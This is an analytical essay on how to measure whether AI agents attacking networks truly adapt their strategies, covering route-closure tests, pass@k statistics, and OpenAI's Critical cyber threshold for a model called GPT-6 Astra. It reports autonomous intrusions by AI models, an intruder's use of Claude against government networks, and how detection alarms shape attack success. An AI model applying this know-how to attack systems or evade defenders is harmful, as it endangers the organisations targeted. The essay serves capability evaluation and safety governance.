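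Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with the institute's finding that the same model broke into a hardened network in every completed run, but the two organisations may mean different things by "hardened". The institute hardened a whole network, where one missed setting could undo much of the work, and it missed one. Irregular attacked current commercial products, whose makers have had years to remove the easy flaws. GPT-6 Astra also improved least at evasion, where it scored 52% against Sol's 51%. In Zero Energy, the only thing to evade was the automatic software.

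### Having another way in

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes tests that the American consultancy Booz Allen ran on a laboratory copy of a factory, with hundreds of devices, real industrial controllers and a robotic arm. The testers told the models only where the sections of the network began and ended. The models, which the article doesn't name, reached all eight objectives. When a defence slowed them down, they often "switched methods or found another route".

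After the one failure that the article follows in detail, the model changed its approach less than that phrase implies. It was trying to take over the screens that operators use to watch the plant. It altered the wrong version of the screen software, found that nothing had changed, then found and altered the live version. This was a competent recovery, and many of the 2025 agents would have got stuck. But both attempts depended on editing the screen software, so a defender who prevented that would have stopped both.

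The same model discovered that a single gateway already had open connections to 14 industrial devices, and it could have sent commands to any of them through the gateway. These 14 ways to disrupt the plant all depended on the gateway, so securing it would have closed them all. The models also relied heavily on default passwords and on the devices' normal means of communication. Default passwords on unrelated devices can be separate weaknesses, so the tests may well have included distinct strategies, but the article doesn't show two complete strategies for reaching the same objective.

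A human attack team from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, needed a second way in when it tested another federal organisation (CISA, 2024). The team exploited an outdated web server and took over one part of the network, but got no further because it had no logins for the Windows part. Meanwhile, it had gained access to the Windows part by sending deceptive emails to employees. There it found unprotected administrator logins and took control of the whole domain.

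If the organisation had updated the web server beforehand, it would have blocked the first approach but not the successful one. The team had only one complete strategy, since the first approach never reached the objective. It was protected because it started the second approach without waiting for the first to fail. An AI attacker could get the same protection by running several agents at once, but only if they started in different places. Twelve agents that all use the same router error would fail together once somebody repaired it.

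### Other developers' models

All the published Zero Energy results are for OpenAI's models, and Irregular compared only GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute expects to test other developers' models on Zero Energy later. It tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones but not on Zero Energy, so the results don't establish Infosecurity Magazine's claim that the Astra models are far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths, though it may be true. Mythos Preview's seven failed attempts in April show that it was unreliable at following a long planted chain, which is a different skill from finding an unplanted one. It has some ability to find unplanted chains, since Mythos broke into a corporate network from outside without a login in the tests that The Next Web described.

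An attack on real networks gives some evidence of what models do when no route has been planted. The industrial security company Dragos reported in May 2026 that an intruder had used commercial AI, mostly Claude, against several Mexican government organisations. A person directed at least part of the work. The AI mapped the organisations' networks and identified a management page for water systems as a possible route to the industrial controls. Dragos found no sign that the intruder reached those controls, and the AI built no new exploit.

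The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open models that anyone can download, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Haigh expects open models to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027. That forecast is based on the gap in general cyber performance. The gap could be wider or narrower for finding unplanted routes, which the institute has so far seen only the two Astra models do on its ranges.

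## How can real flexibility be told from lucky sampling?

An agent that can't adapt at all will still succeed sometimes if a tester runs it often enough. Suppose each run is an independent draw that succeeds with probability p. All k runs fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If an agent has a 0.3 probability of success on each independent run, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%, even if it learns nothing from its failures.

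Luck can produce variety too. On the small example network, suppose an agent picks route A or route C at random at the start of each run, never changes course, and succeeds 30% of the time with either. Each run then has a 15% chance of succeeding by A and a 15% chance of succeeding by C. The chance that ten runs include at least one success by each route is

1 − 2 × 0.85^10 + 0.7^10 = 63%.

A tester would probably see two distinct strategies succeed and might conclude that the agent adapts, when it has only tossed a coin.

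*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that runs of the same agent on the same task diverge early, often within the first few percent of their tokens, and that these small random differences grow into different solution strategies.

The formula applies to one task at a time, because p varies between tasks. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) reports that a model trained for capture-the-flag tasks solved 7.7% of one benchmark with one attempt and 9.6% with two. If p had been 7.7% on every task, two attempts would have solved 14.8%. The lower figure implies that after solving a task once, the model would solve it again about 75% of the time. When a few tasks are easy for the model and most are too hard, extra attempts solve fewer additional tasks than the average success rate suggests.

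### Four tests

Four tests can help distinguish a flexible agent from a lucky one, which picks a route at the start of each run and never reconsiders it. The tests are ordered roughly from weaker to stronger evidence that the agent has more than one way to reach the objective.

| Test | Lucky agent | Flexible agent |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback: compare changes of plan after informative and uninformative failures | changes plan equally often after both | changes plan more often after informative failures |
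| Run length: compare one long run with several fresh short runs, using the same total tokens | does about equally well, apart from the cost of starting again | does better in the long run |
| Route closure: repair the weakness that successful runs used, then run the task again | loses every success that used the closed route | recovers some of those successes by another route |
| Instructed routes: tell the agent to use each alternative in turn | completes only routes it already takes by chance | also completes routes it hasn't taken unprompted |

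### Feedback

A failure is informative if it gives the agent a reason to doubt its plan. If the website turns out to run a version with the flaw fixed, the agent should try a different route. A dropped connection or a typo in the agent's own command is almost no evidence against the route, so the agent should usually try again.

Suppose an agent changes strategy after 12 of 20 informative failures and 4 of 20 uninformative ones. If the kind of failure made no difference, a gap at least this large in that direction would appear only about 1% of the time. This figure holds only if the 40 failures come from separate runs, since failures within a run affect one another.

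No study described here has made this comparison for attacks, but *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) provides some related evidence. It tested six models on software, mathematics, medical and expert-knowledge tasks, and let each model submit many answers within a run. In one condition, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. In the other, it was told whether the answer was right. In both conditions, the model was invited to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach.

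Feedback helped on two of the five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, repeated submissions raised the share solved by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. The other three benchmarks showed no significant difference. Successful runs didn't reliably need fewer submissions when they had feedback, so feedback may have kept the models searching longer without improving their attempts.

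The same experiment shows how often models kept giving the same answer. The harness ended a run when a second model judged at least three answers in a row equivalent. Among runs that never solved the task, even though the model was told that every answer was wrong, the share that ended this way was 86% on FrontierMath (a set of mathematics problems), 92% on Humanity's Last Exam, and 99% on SWE-Bench Pro. The share was 61% on command-line tasks, where the environment also gives feedback.

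In security, *ATOBench* (2026) pairs ordinary runs of penetration-testing agents with runs in which the test alters the target's responses. In one pair, the model Qwen3.7-Max quickly got proof of a database flaw in the ordinary run. In the altered run, its probes came back empty, and it spent turns 8 to 20 trying variations of the same attack, then later reported the flaw without adequate evidence. The flaw was real, so persisting wasn't foolish. One pair can't show how often agents behave this way, but such pairs can hold the agent and target fixed while changing what a failure reveals, as the feedback test requires.

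*CyberBinGym* (2026) has examples of agents that did change direction. It gives agents a patched program as a clue for attacking a service that still has the flaw. In four successful runs, OpenAI's coding agent Codex investigated a difference between the versions, rejected it as a lead, and then found and exploited a flaw elsewhere. *CyberBinGym* acknowledges that the records can't show whether Codex would have found that flaw without the false lead. The records also cover only successful runs, so they don't show how often an agent rejected a lead and then failed.

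Even a clear result on the feedback test would not show that an agent can complete an attack, since it may abandon a hopeless plan at the right moment and then be unable to complete another. The harness may also have prompted the change, as the critic in CTFExplorer can.

### One long run or several short ones

Suppose an agent learns nothing during a run, so its chance of success in the next million tokens is the same however long it has been working. If successes arrive at an average rate of r per million tokens, the chance of success within B million tokens is 1 − e^(−rB). Splitting the budget into k separate runs gives

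1 − (e^(−rB/k))^k = 1 − e^(−rB),

which is the same chance. If the long run does better, the agent must be carrying something useful forward. If it does worse, the agent is probably getting stuck, and a fresh start frees it.

One long run can succeed more often than several short ones even if the agent never changes strategy, because it keeps what it has already learned about the network. Suppose the agent has 10 million tokens and needs half a million to map the network before it can attack. One long run leaves 9.5 million tokens for attacking, while ten short runs leave only 5 million in total because each must map the network again. With r = 0.2, the long run succeeds 85% of the time, and at least one of the short runs succeeds 63% of the time. Attacks that take a long time also bias the comparison toward the long run, because a short run may end before even a perfect agent could finish.

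McFadyen and colleagues made this comparison by dividing a fixed token budget among one, two, five or ten runs. At the largest budget they tested on each benchmark, the average results across models were:

| Benchmark | Token budget | Solved with one long run | Solved by at least one of ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% |
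| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% |

At the largest token budget, ten short runs beat one long run on every benchmark, but only by a few points on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment, as an attacking agent does. On those tasks, the short runs did better only near the top of the budget range, starting somewhere between 23 and 30 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, for example. At smaller budgets, each short run was too short to get far.

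Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did better with one long run than with ten short ones, although the test had only twelve problems. The newer models may be better at recovering from a bad start, or they may solve more problems on the first attempt, so the other nine runs add less.

The comparison left out security tasks, but McFadyen and colleagues report how attack performance grew with the length of a run. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and three of five were still improving at 100 million on The Last Ones. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with budget, and notes that longer runs allow more exploration and more chances to recover. Neither study shows whether spending the extra tokens on fresh runs would have worked better.

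In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) found that the answer can reverse as the budget grows. They studied programming, optimisation and machine-learning problems where every submission gets a score, so they could follow an agent's best result throughout a session. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

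On this scale, the gain from luck alone can be calculated exactly. If someone makes n + m independent attempts, each is equally likely to be the best. The best of n attempts therefore beats the best of the other m with odds of n to m, which is a lead of 400 × log10(n/m) points. Making ten times as many attempts gains 400 points on any task.

Four coding agents each worked on 14 problems with up to 100 million tokens. At small budgets, several improved by more than 400 points for each tenfold increase, so continuing helped them more than starting again would have. In the combined results, all four had fallen below that rate by the largest budgets. On one packing puzzle, splitting 100 million tokens among three sessions beat one long session by 264 points (equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons) and ten short sessions by 355 points (about 89%).

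In these tasks, unlike in most attacks, the agent can see its score rise. An attacker looking for a hidden string may see little sign of progress until the end. Still, an agent could pass the run-length test at one budget and fail it at a larger one, so a single comparison isn't enough to tell real flexibility from lucky sampling.

The methods being compared also need the same total budget. In robotics, *SEAR* (2026) found that the best of three full-length runs scored 17 points higher on one benchmark than a single run, but the three runs together used three times the budget.

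### Closing the route

Suppose two models each reach the same objective in 12 of 20 runs. One always uses route X, while the other uses X, Y and Z four times each, and the three routes have no weakness in common. Both have a success rate of 60% and the same pass@k for every k. The tester then fixes the weakness behind X and runs each model another 20 times.

| | Single-route model | Three-route model |
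|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | X 12, failed 8 | X 4, Y 4, Z 4, failed 8 |
| Expected successes if blocked runs never change plan | 0 | 8 |
| Expected successes if every blocked run finds another route | 12 | 12 |

The three-route model keeps eight successes without adapting, because those runs never depended on X. Succeeding after the repair shows that the model has other routes, but it needs more than eight successes to show that it switches routes. Twenty runs are barely enough to detect this, since a model with a true success rate of 40% would still get 12 or more successes about 6% of the time. Distinguishing a 40% success rate from a 60% one with reasonable confidence takes roughly 100 runs before the repair and 100 after it.

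A tester who reads the transcripts needs far fewer runs. If the agent tries X, finds it closed and then succeeds through Y, the tester can see that it changed strategy. If the agent instead notices during its first look around that X is unavailable and starts with Y, that is also a useful ability, although the agent never had to recover from a failed attack.

The single-route model may drop to zero, which would mean that it depended on X under these conditions. Or it may have an alternative that it never used, because X was easier or because training had made it unlikely to start on Y, as in Zhou and Li's number puzzles. Twenty runs down the same route don't show whether the model has another.

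Zero successes in 20 runs after the repair isn't quite conclusive either, because the true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. The tester also has to know that Y or Z is still open and within reach, because every agent will fail if the repair closed the only complete route.

### What published tests have closed

No published study appears to have fixed a weakness that an agent exploited on a network and then rerun the agent to see whether it found a different strategy. The closest test of AI attackers is an experiment with Firefox that Anthropic describes in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

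The model received crashes from 50 categories, which Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. It had to turn one into an attack that read a secret and copied it elsewhere. The test covered only the browser's JavaScript engine, without the barriers that normally contain an attack. Anthropic ran 250 trials, five per category, and told the model which category to start from in each one. Almost every successful run ended up using the same two bugs, regardless of the starting category.

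Anthropic then repeated the experiment without the crashes from those two bugs. A third party's transcription of the charts, *Firefox 147*, gives these results:

| Model | All crashes: partial or full success | All crashes: full success | Top two bugs removed: partial or full success | Top two bugs removed: full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.4% | about 0% | 12.0% | 0.8% |
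| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 0.8% | 7.6% | about 0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.0% | 72.4% | 85.2% | 4.4% |

Mythos Preview's full successes fell from 181 to 11, assuming the second version also had 250 trials. A lucky agent could have produced those 11 without adapting. If 11 of the original 181 successes had used other bugs, it would still have been fair to say that "almost every" success used the same bugs, and 11 would have remained in the second version.

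The partial successes are more informative. The share of runs that gained some control but didn't finish rose from 11.6% to 80.8%. Without the bugs it used most, the model regularly made progress with others but rarely completed the attack. Anthropic concludes that Mythos Preview can use four distinct bugs, compared with one for Opus 4.6. So it does have alternatives, though weak ones. At a full-success rate of 4.4% per run, an attacker would need about 16 independent runs for an even chance of at least one full success.

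Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better without the two bugs, going from 11 partial successes to 30 partial or full ones. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suggests that Sonnet recognised these two as the best bugs but couldn't exploit them, and explored the others more deeply once they were gone. If so, Sonnet had an alternative from the start but missed it because it kept to a more attractive plan.

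The experiment falls short of a route-closure test. Anthropic describes removing the crashes that gave the models clues, not repairing the bugs, so the weaknesses may have remained. The models also never had to discover that an attack no longer worked. The tests ran with the models' built-in reasoning mode off, though a separate tool let them write out thoughts between actions.

According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 later completed the original version in 245 of 250 trials, up from 221 for Mythos 5. Those results don't include a version without the favoured bugs, so they don't show whether the newer model learned more routes or became more reliable with the same two.

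*P2Patch* (2026), a study of automatic software repair, did close a route in the software itself. After its attacking agent triggered a flaw, the system produced a patch that blocked that attack, and the agent then attacked the patched program. In 41% of runs, it found at least one more way to trigger the same flaw. These agents kept trying after their first attack stopped working, but their later successes don't count as distinct strategies, because they relied on incomplete patches and a full repair of that one flaw would have stopped them all.

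A test for cheating on programming tasks comes closer in method. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), researchers removed shortcuts that agents had used to reach protected answers, then replayed the recorded actions and ran agents again from the start. In one case, the replay showed that the original shortcut was closed, but one of seven new attempts reached the same content through an extra copy, which replay alone would have missed.

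After the researchers removed the copy, two models made up to four attempts each in another set of runs and found no way through. This is modest reassurance, because if a route works in one attempt out of seven, eight attempts will all miss it 29% of the time.

### Telling the agent which route to take

If the single-route model fails the route-closure test after the repair, telling it to use Y in a new run can show why. If it then completes Y, it has the skill but didn't find or choose that route. If it still fails, it probably can't carry out Y, at least with that harness and budget.

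However, telling the agent to use Y gives it part of the answer. An agent that sometimes picks Y by luck will also succeed when told to use it. So this test shows which routes an agent can carry out, but not whether it would switch to one of them after a failure.

Agents also don't always follow the instruction. In the Firefox experiment, the prompt assigned a starting point, but almost all the successful runs moved to the same two bugs. If an agent went back to X, we would learn little about Y from its success.

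The ExploitGym benchmark gives an agent one of 869 known flaws to exploit, and a judge checks whether a successful attack used that flaw. Anthropic says that agents sometimes get in through a different one. Its own results count only attacks on the assigned flaw, which suits a test of whether the model can carry out that particular attack. But the excluded attacks include cases where the agent found another way in, and the number of such cases would be useful evidence of flexibility. The judge in these tests was also the model that carried out the attack, so it could make the same mistakes.

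### Memorised solutions

An agent may also succeed through memory, rather than luck or flexibility, because its training data contained a solution to the task. It would then look very consistent. If it had seen several published solutions, it might even pass a route-closure test by moving from one to the next.

Honarvar, Gorzynski and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, tested for the simplest kind of memory by rewriting tasks without changing the weakness or the way to exploit it. They took 16 capture-the-flag tasks written in Python and made 24 versions of each, including the original. Some versions had new names for everything in the code. Others had useless loops or functions, misleading comments, or code that a program had scrambled and compressed. The researchers checked that the original solution still worked on the rewritten versions.

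They ran 13 configurations of nine models five times on every version, nearly 25,000 runs in total. Each run had a budget of 200,000 tokens.

| Version of the task | Runs that solved it |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| New names | 97.3% |
| Misleading comments | 97.0% |
| Useless loops | 88.5% |
| Loops, conditions, functions and comments combined | 64.0% |
| Combined additions and new names | 55.7% |
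| Any version put through the scrambling program | 22.9–28.8% |

The new names hardly hurt the models' performance, though they should have if the models had been matching the original text to stored answers. The larger drops probably happened because the code was hard to read. Agents issued almost twice as many commands on the combined version as on the original, and 97.9% of all failures came from running out of tokens rather than submitting wrong answers.

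In one failed run on a scrambled task, DeepSeek had the right idea but made a small error in its script. It then used up most of its budget trying several worse approaches before returning to the first one. DeepSeek changed its plan even though the error was not evidence against the idea.

Honarvar and colleagues also compared four models at high and minimal reasoning settings, scoring each configuration by how often it outperformed the others. High reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score from 46.4% to 52.4% and lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 60.4% to 56.1%. Qwen 3 Max and Kimi K2 changed by about one point or less. On these tasks, the reasoning setting made no consistent difference to how well models handled the rewrites.

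A model could still solve a rewritten task by remembering the idea behind a published solution. If that solution explains that a code can be broken because of how it was generated, the explanation still applies after every name has changed. Three of the tasks were also too easy to reveal much, since they required little more than running the supplied file. And because every version of a task keeps the same weakness, success across the versions shows that one strategy is robust but doesn't show that the model has a second one.

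Testing whether an agent remembers the idea requires changing the weakness itself or using a target that nobody has written about, as the AI Security Institute did with Zero Energy. The best evidence of flexibility would come from using such a target and blocking a route the agent has already taken, because the agent could then rely on neither that route nor a published solution.

### How many runs are enough?

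Most of the studies described here have too few runs to rule out much. If an agent succeeds in all of n runs, the lowest success rate consistent with that result, at one-sided 95% confidence, is the value of p for which

p^n = 0.05.

For n = 12, p is 0.78, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy put its success rate there above about 78%, but they don't establish that it always succeeds.

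The same calculation limits what a tester can conclude about routes. Suppose all 12 runs had used one route. If the agent takes a different route with probability q, the chance of not seeing one in 12 runs is (1 − q)^12, which falls to about 5% at q = 0.22. At 95% confidence, the tester could conclude only that the agent takes a different route in at most about 22% of runs.

| Runs, all by the same route | Another route could still appear in up to |
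|---|---|
| 5 | 45% of runs |
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per success on Zero Energy, 59 runs would cost about $10,000. These limits assume independent runs.

Comparing agents takes even more runs. On The Last Ones, the earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and the later version in 6 of 10. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large in the later version's favour would still appear about 18% of the time. For coding agents, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that detecting one model upgrade took about 21 runs of each model, and that distinguishing agents that used the same model took roughly 39 to 113.

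To guard against flukes, McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if at least two of five runs solve it. A model with a 10% chance per run meets that standard 8% of the time, and one with a 30% chance meets it 47% of the time. By this measure, newer models could solve more of the capture-the-flag tasks than older ones, and did so more reliably. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the overall progress, but the results don't show whether the newer models gained more strategies for each task.

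After a repair blocks an agent's route, a few runs can be enough to show whether it can find another. If it succeeds half the time, there is a 97% chance that it will do so at least once in five runs.

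## What does this change in judging whether a capability threshold has been reached?

A developer deciding how dangerous a model is rarely has the results of a route-closure test. Most of the scores it does have record only whether the model succeeded. It has to use these scores to judge whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has said stronger safeguards must apply. The judgment can disrupt the developer's plans. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections.

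### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's framework is a good test case because part of it explicitly mentions strategy and the company has published its reasons for applying the framework to a particular model. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have their own frameworks.

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Critical is the highest level of cyber capability and High is the one below it. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI repeated when it applied them in September 2026:

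- The zero-day condition is that the model, without human help, can find zero-days of every severity and build working attacks on them "in many hardened real-world critical systems".
- The strategy condition is that the model, given only a broad goal, can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

A model meets the strategy condition by making a new plan for a hardened target and carrying it out, even if it couldn't find another plan once a defender blocked the first. The plural "strategies" most likely means one for each target, since the sentence setting the condition mentions neither a blocked route nor a second attempt.

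"Novel" is also ambiguous. If it means that nobody has published the strategy for that target, almost any success on a private network counts, even one that chains together familiar techniques. Hardly any success would count if the strategy had to be a kind of attack that nobody has used before.

The wording may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

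### Why OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra there

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had them. OpenAI said this level means Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This explanation paraphrases the zero-day condition but omits the strategy condition.

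The evidence leans the same way. Most of the automated tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concern flaws in software:

- ExploitBench has 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. Astra got a perfect score.
- A newer set has 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days of its own along the way.
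- SRE-Bench has 262 programs to analyse without their source code. Astra fully solved 99.2% of them in at least one of four attempts, against 68.7% for Sol.
- Sandbox Bench has 22 targets modelled on the kinds of software in OpenAI's internal systems. Astra broke 10 and Sol broke 1. All but one of the flaws were zero-days.

OpenAI's security experts also set Astra to work on real products, including a browser and the core of an operating system. They gave the model a goal, the source code, common tools and up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas or steer its research.

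In the browser test, Astra had a complete working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. This is close to a route-closure test, because an attack that had worked ran into new protections and the model got past them. But the experts told Astra to adapt the attack, so it didn't have to decide for itself to change its plan. OpenAI also withholds the details, so outsiders can't tell whether the second version relied on the same flaws.

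OpenAI's two accounts of the operating-system test differ on how many flaws Astra used. Both say it found several, but the September announcement says it combined them into one attack, while the system card says it used one of them. If the attack needed all the flaws, a defender could stop it by fixing any one. If it needed only one, the others might be starting points for other ways to reach the same goal, although completing an attack with a flaw takes much more than showing that the flaw exists.

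There is strong evidence that Astra finds and exploits unknown flaws, but weaker evidence that it can do so in "many hardened" systems. OpenAI describes only those two hardened targets, and its outside tester, Irregular, saw no success against fully hardened ones. OpenAI may well have more evidence than it published.

### What Zero Energy adds

The AI Security Institute's result on Zero Energy came after the designation and played no part in it. The result is more direct evidence about the strategy condition than most of the system card, because GPT-6 Astra was given only an objective, with no planted route, and succeeded in every completed run.

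The result still doesn't clearly meet the threshold. It supports "devise and execute" well, but "end-to-end" is doubtful because the router error gave the model more access than the institute intended. Mathur also quotes the institute as saying that a real attacker would still have to get initial access and avoid or outpace a security team.

None of this could have changed Astra's level, because meeting either condition is enough. It would matter for a model that can break into companies through stolen passwords and misconfigurations but rarely finds new software flaws. That model might meet the strategy condition but do badly on nearly every test listed above, so a developer relying on those tests could assign it too low a level.

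### What a failed test rules out

One completed route is enough to show that a model can attack a hardened target, but showing that it can't would require a developer to consider every route the model might take. If a test ignores these different routes, a failed attack is therefore much weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability than a successful attack is that the model has it.

Suppose a model can complete 20% of the kinds of route that real networks offer. In a test with one planted route, chosen at random, it has an 80% chance of failing however often the tester runs it. On a network with five such routes, the chance that it can complete at least one is

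1 − 0.8^5 = 67%,

assuming that the routes are independent and the model finds them all. The developer sees a model that fails, and most networks of that size have a way in that it could use.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a benchmark designed to address this problem. It distinguishes three levels of test: single tasks, paths that follow one branch of an attack tree, and whole campaigns with several possible paths. The designers start from real incidents, work out the attackers' choices and constraints, write these up as attack trees, and build new private environments around them. Some scenarios have simulated employees who respond to deception, and monitoring tools that react to the attacker's actions.

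Irregular also describes recording when a model chooses the wrong branch, when its plans reach dead ends, and how far its decisions depart from the best ones. A model that succeeds by a slower branch would presumably score worse on that last measure. These records could show whether Astra changed strategy, but the published results for Astra contain only success rates.

The scoring rules can hide an alternative route even after a model has used it. In one ExploitBench task, OpenAI gave Astra a description of a known flaw and the patch for it. Astra failed to exploit that flaw, but then recalled a different known flaw from its training data and used it to take control of the engine.

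OpenAI cites this case as a sign that contamination may have inflated the score, which is fair, since the model remembered the second flaw rather than discovering it. But the model also changed strategy after a failure. ExploitBench gives full credit for taking control of the engine, which is the better rule for judging whether an attacker could do so. ExploitGym would have given no credit, because it counts only attacks on the assigned flaw. The recalled flaw would be little use against an updated browser, because the browser's makers fixed it long ago. The two zero-days that Astra used on the newer V8 set are more worrying for that reason.

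On another benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, OpenAI came close to properly checking which routes attacks took. The public grader couldn't reliably identify the flaw an attack depended on, so OpenAI had another agent read the record of the run and check whether repairing the target code would stop the attack. The same check can distinguish two strategies. OpenAI used it to discard attacks on the wrong flaw, but those attacks could instead be counted as alternatives.

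A developer can reduce the damage from misleading failures by treating them cautiously. In August, for example, OpenAI tightened its controls because it couldn't rule out the Critical level. Such caution helps only if the tests produce some sign of danger.

### What "solved at least once" leaves out

GPT-6 Astra solved 9 of 10 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59%, so it looks much more capable by the first measure than by the second.

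The average includes the scenario that Astra never solved, which contributes zero. If all ten scenarios have equal weight, the other nine average

(10 × 59%) / 9 = 66%.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 6 of 10 scenarios with an average of 27%, the same calculation gives 45%. Astra therefore solved more scenarios than Sol and was more reliable on the ones it could solve. But an attacker who picked one of the nine scenarios Astra solved at random and made one attempt would fail about a third of the time. The average doesn't show the spread, so the success rate may be near 100% on some of the nine and near 10% on others.

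An "at least once" figure also depends on the number of runs, which Irregular's article on Astra doesn't give. A tester can raise the figure by running more attempts.

ExploitBench pools its attempts in a similar way. Its automatic grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control. Astra had five attempts at each flaw, and the score counts every sign that appeared in any of them. If two attempts showed six signs each, four of them in common, and the other three attempts showed none, the score would be 8 out of 16, even though no single attempt showed more than 6.

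Even a perfect score leaves room for failure. If a model took full control in 60% of attempts at every flaw, independently each time, its chance of doing so at least once in five attempts would be 99.0% per flaw. Its chance of a perfect score on all 41 would be

(1 − 0.4^5)^41 = 66%.

A model that fails four times in ten would thus get a perfect score more than half the time. A perfect score alone doesn't establish that Astra's true success rate is above 60%, but it probably is, because Astra also scored 100% at the lowest reasoning setting that OpenAI tested.

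### Retries and alarms

None of this makes pass@k a bad measure. Whether it suits a threat depends on what a failed attempt costs the attacker.

Suppose each run succeeds with probability p, and a failed run raises an alarm with probability d. To begin with, assume that an alarm ends the attack for good. Each run then has three possible endings: success, with probability p; a failure that raises the alarm, with probability (1 − p)d; or a quiet failure, after which the attacker tries again. Quiet failures only delay the outcome, so with unlimited retries the chance of succeeding before an alarm is

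P = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If failures are never noticed, d is 0 and P is 100%. With a limit of k attempts, P would instead be pass@k. If every failure is noticed, d is 1 and P equals p, the single-run success rate. The two standard measures, pass@k and the single-run success rate, therefore describe the two extremes, and most real attacks fall between them.

Now suppose the defender responds to an alarm by closing only the route the agent used. An agent with three distinct, equally good strategies can then start over twice, which raises its chance of success from P to 1 − (1 − P)^3.

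| Chance that a failed run raises an alarm | 10% success per run, one strategy | 10% per run, three strategies | 60% per run, one strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 53% | 89% | 94% |
| 50% | 18% | 45% | 75% |
| 100% | 10% | 27% | 60% |

When nobody is monitoring the attack, extra strategies add nothing here, because the agent eventually gets in with the one it has. When the defender notices some of the failures, extra strategies help a good deal, but neither pass@k nor the single-run success rate reflects that gain. Raising the success rate from 10% to 60% helps even more in these examples. The calculations favor the attacker in one respect, because they assume the defender closes only one route after an alarm, and defenders usually do more.

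Pass@k is the right measure for most of OpenAI's software tests, because an attacker can download a browser or an operating system and fail a thousand times on their own machine without anyone knowing. Money is what limits the attacker, so it makes sense for OpenAI to add up the tokens from all four attempts when it reports pass@4 on SRE-Bench.

OpenAI applies the same logic to attacks on its own models. In one set of tests, an automated attacker tries over several turns to get past a model's refusals, and the model counts as resisting n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This measure can differ greatly from a per-attempt average. Astra's resistance to hidden instructions in outside material averaged 99.79% per attempt, up from 96.23%. If attempts were independent, the chance of resisting 100 in a row would have risen from 2% to 81%.

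The single-run rate suits attacks on a live network that people are monitoring. CyScenarioBench's environments include monitoring, so 59% is the more relevant number for a first attempt, while "9 of 10" describes an attacker who can try repeatedly. Irregular reports that Astra hardly improved on Sol at evasion, so Astra's progress seems to come more from a higher p than from a lower d.

Judging many attacks requires both pass@k and the single-attempt success rate, because an attacker may develop a tool in private and then use it against a live target. If each attempt to build the tool succeeds 30% of the time and the attacker makes ten, the chance that at least one works is about 97%. If using the tool on the network then succeeds 60% of the time and allows no second try, the whole attack succeeds about 58% of the time. Scoring the entire attack by pass@10 would make it look nearly certain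 to succeed, while scoring both stages by a single attempt would give 18%.

### Fixes that remove less than the score suggests

Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 60% of runs, and the developer adds a safeguard that blocks the technique it used most. The risk may not fall by as much as the score does. In the earlier two-model example, blocking the single-route model's route could reduce its success rate to zero, while the three-route model would keep two thirds of its successes without changing its behaviour.

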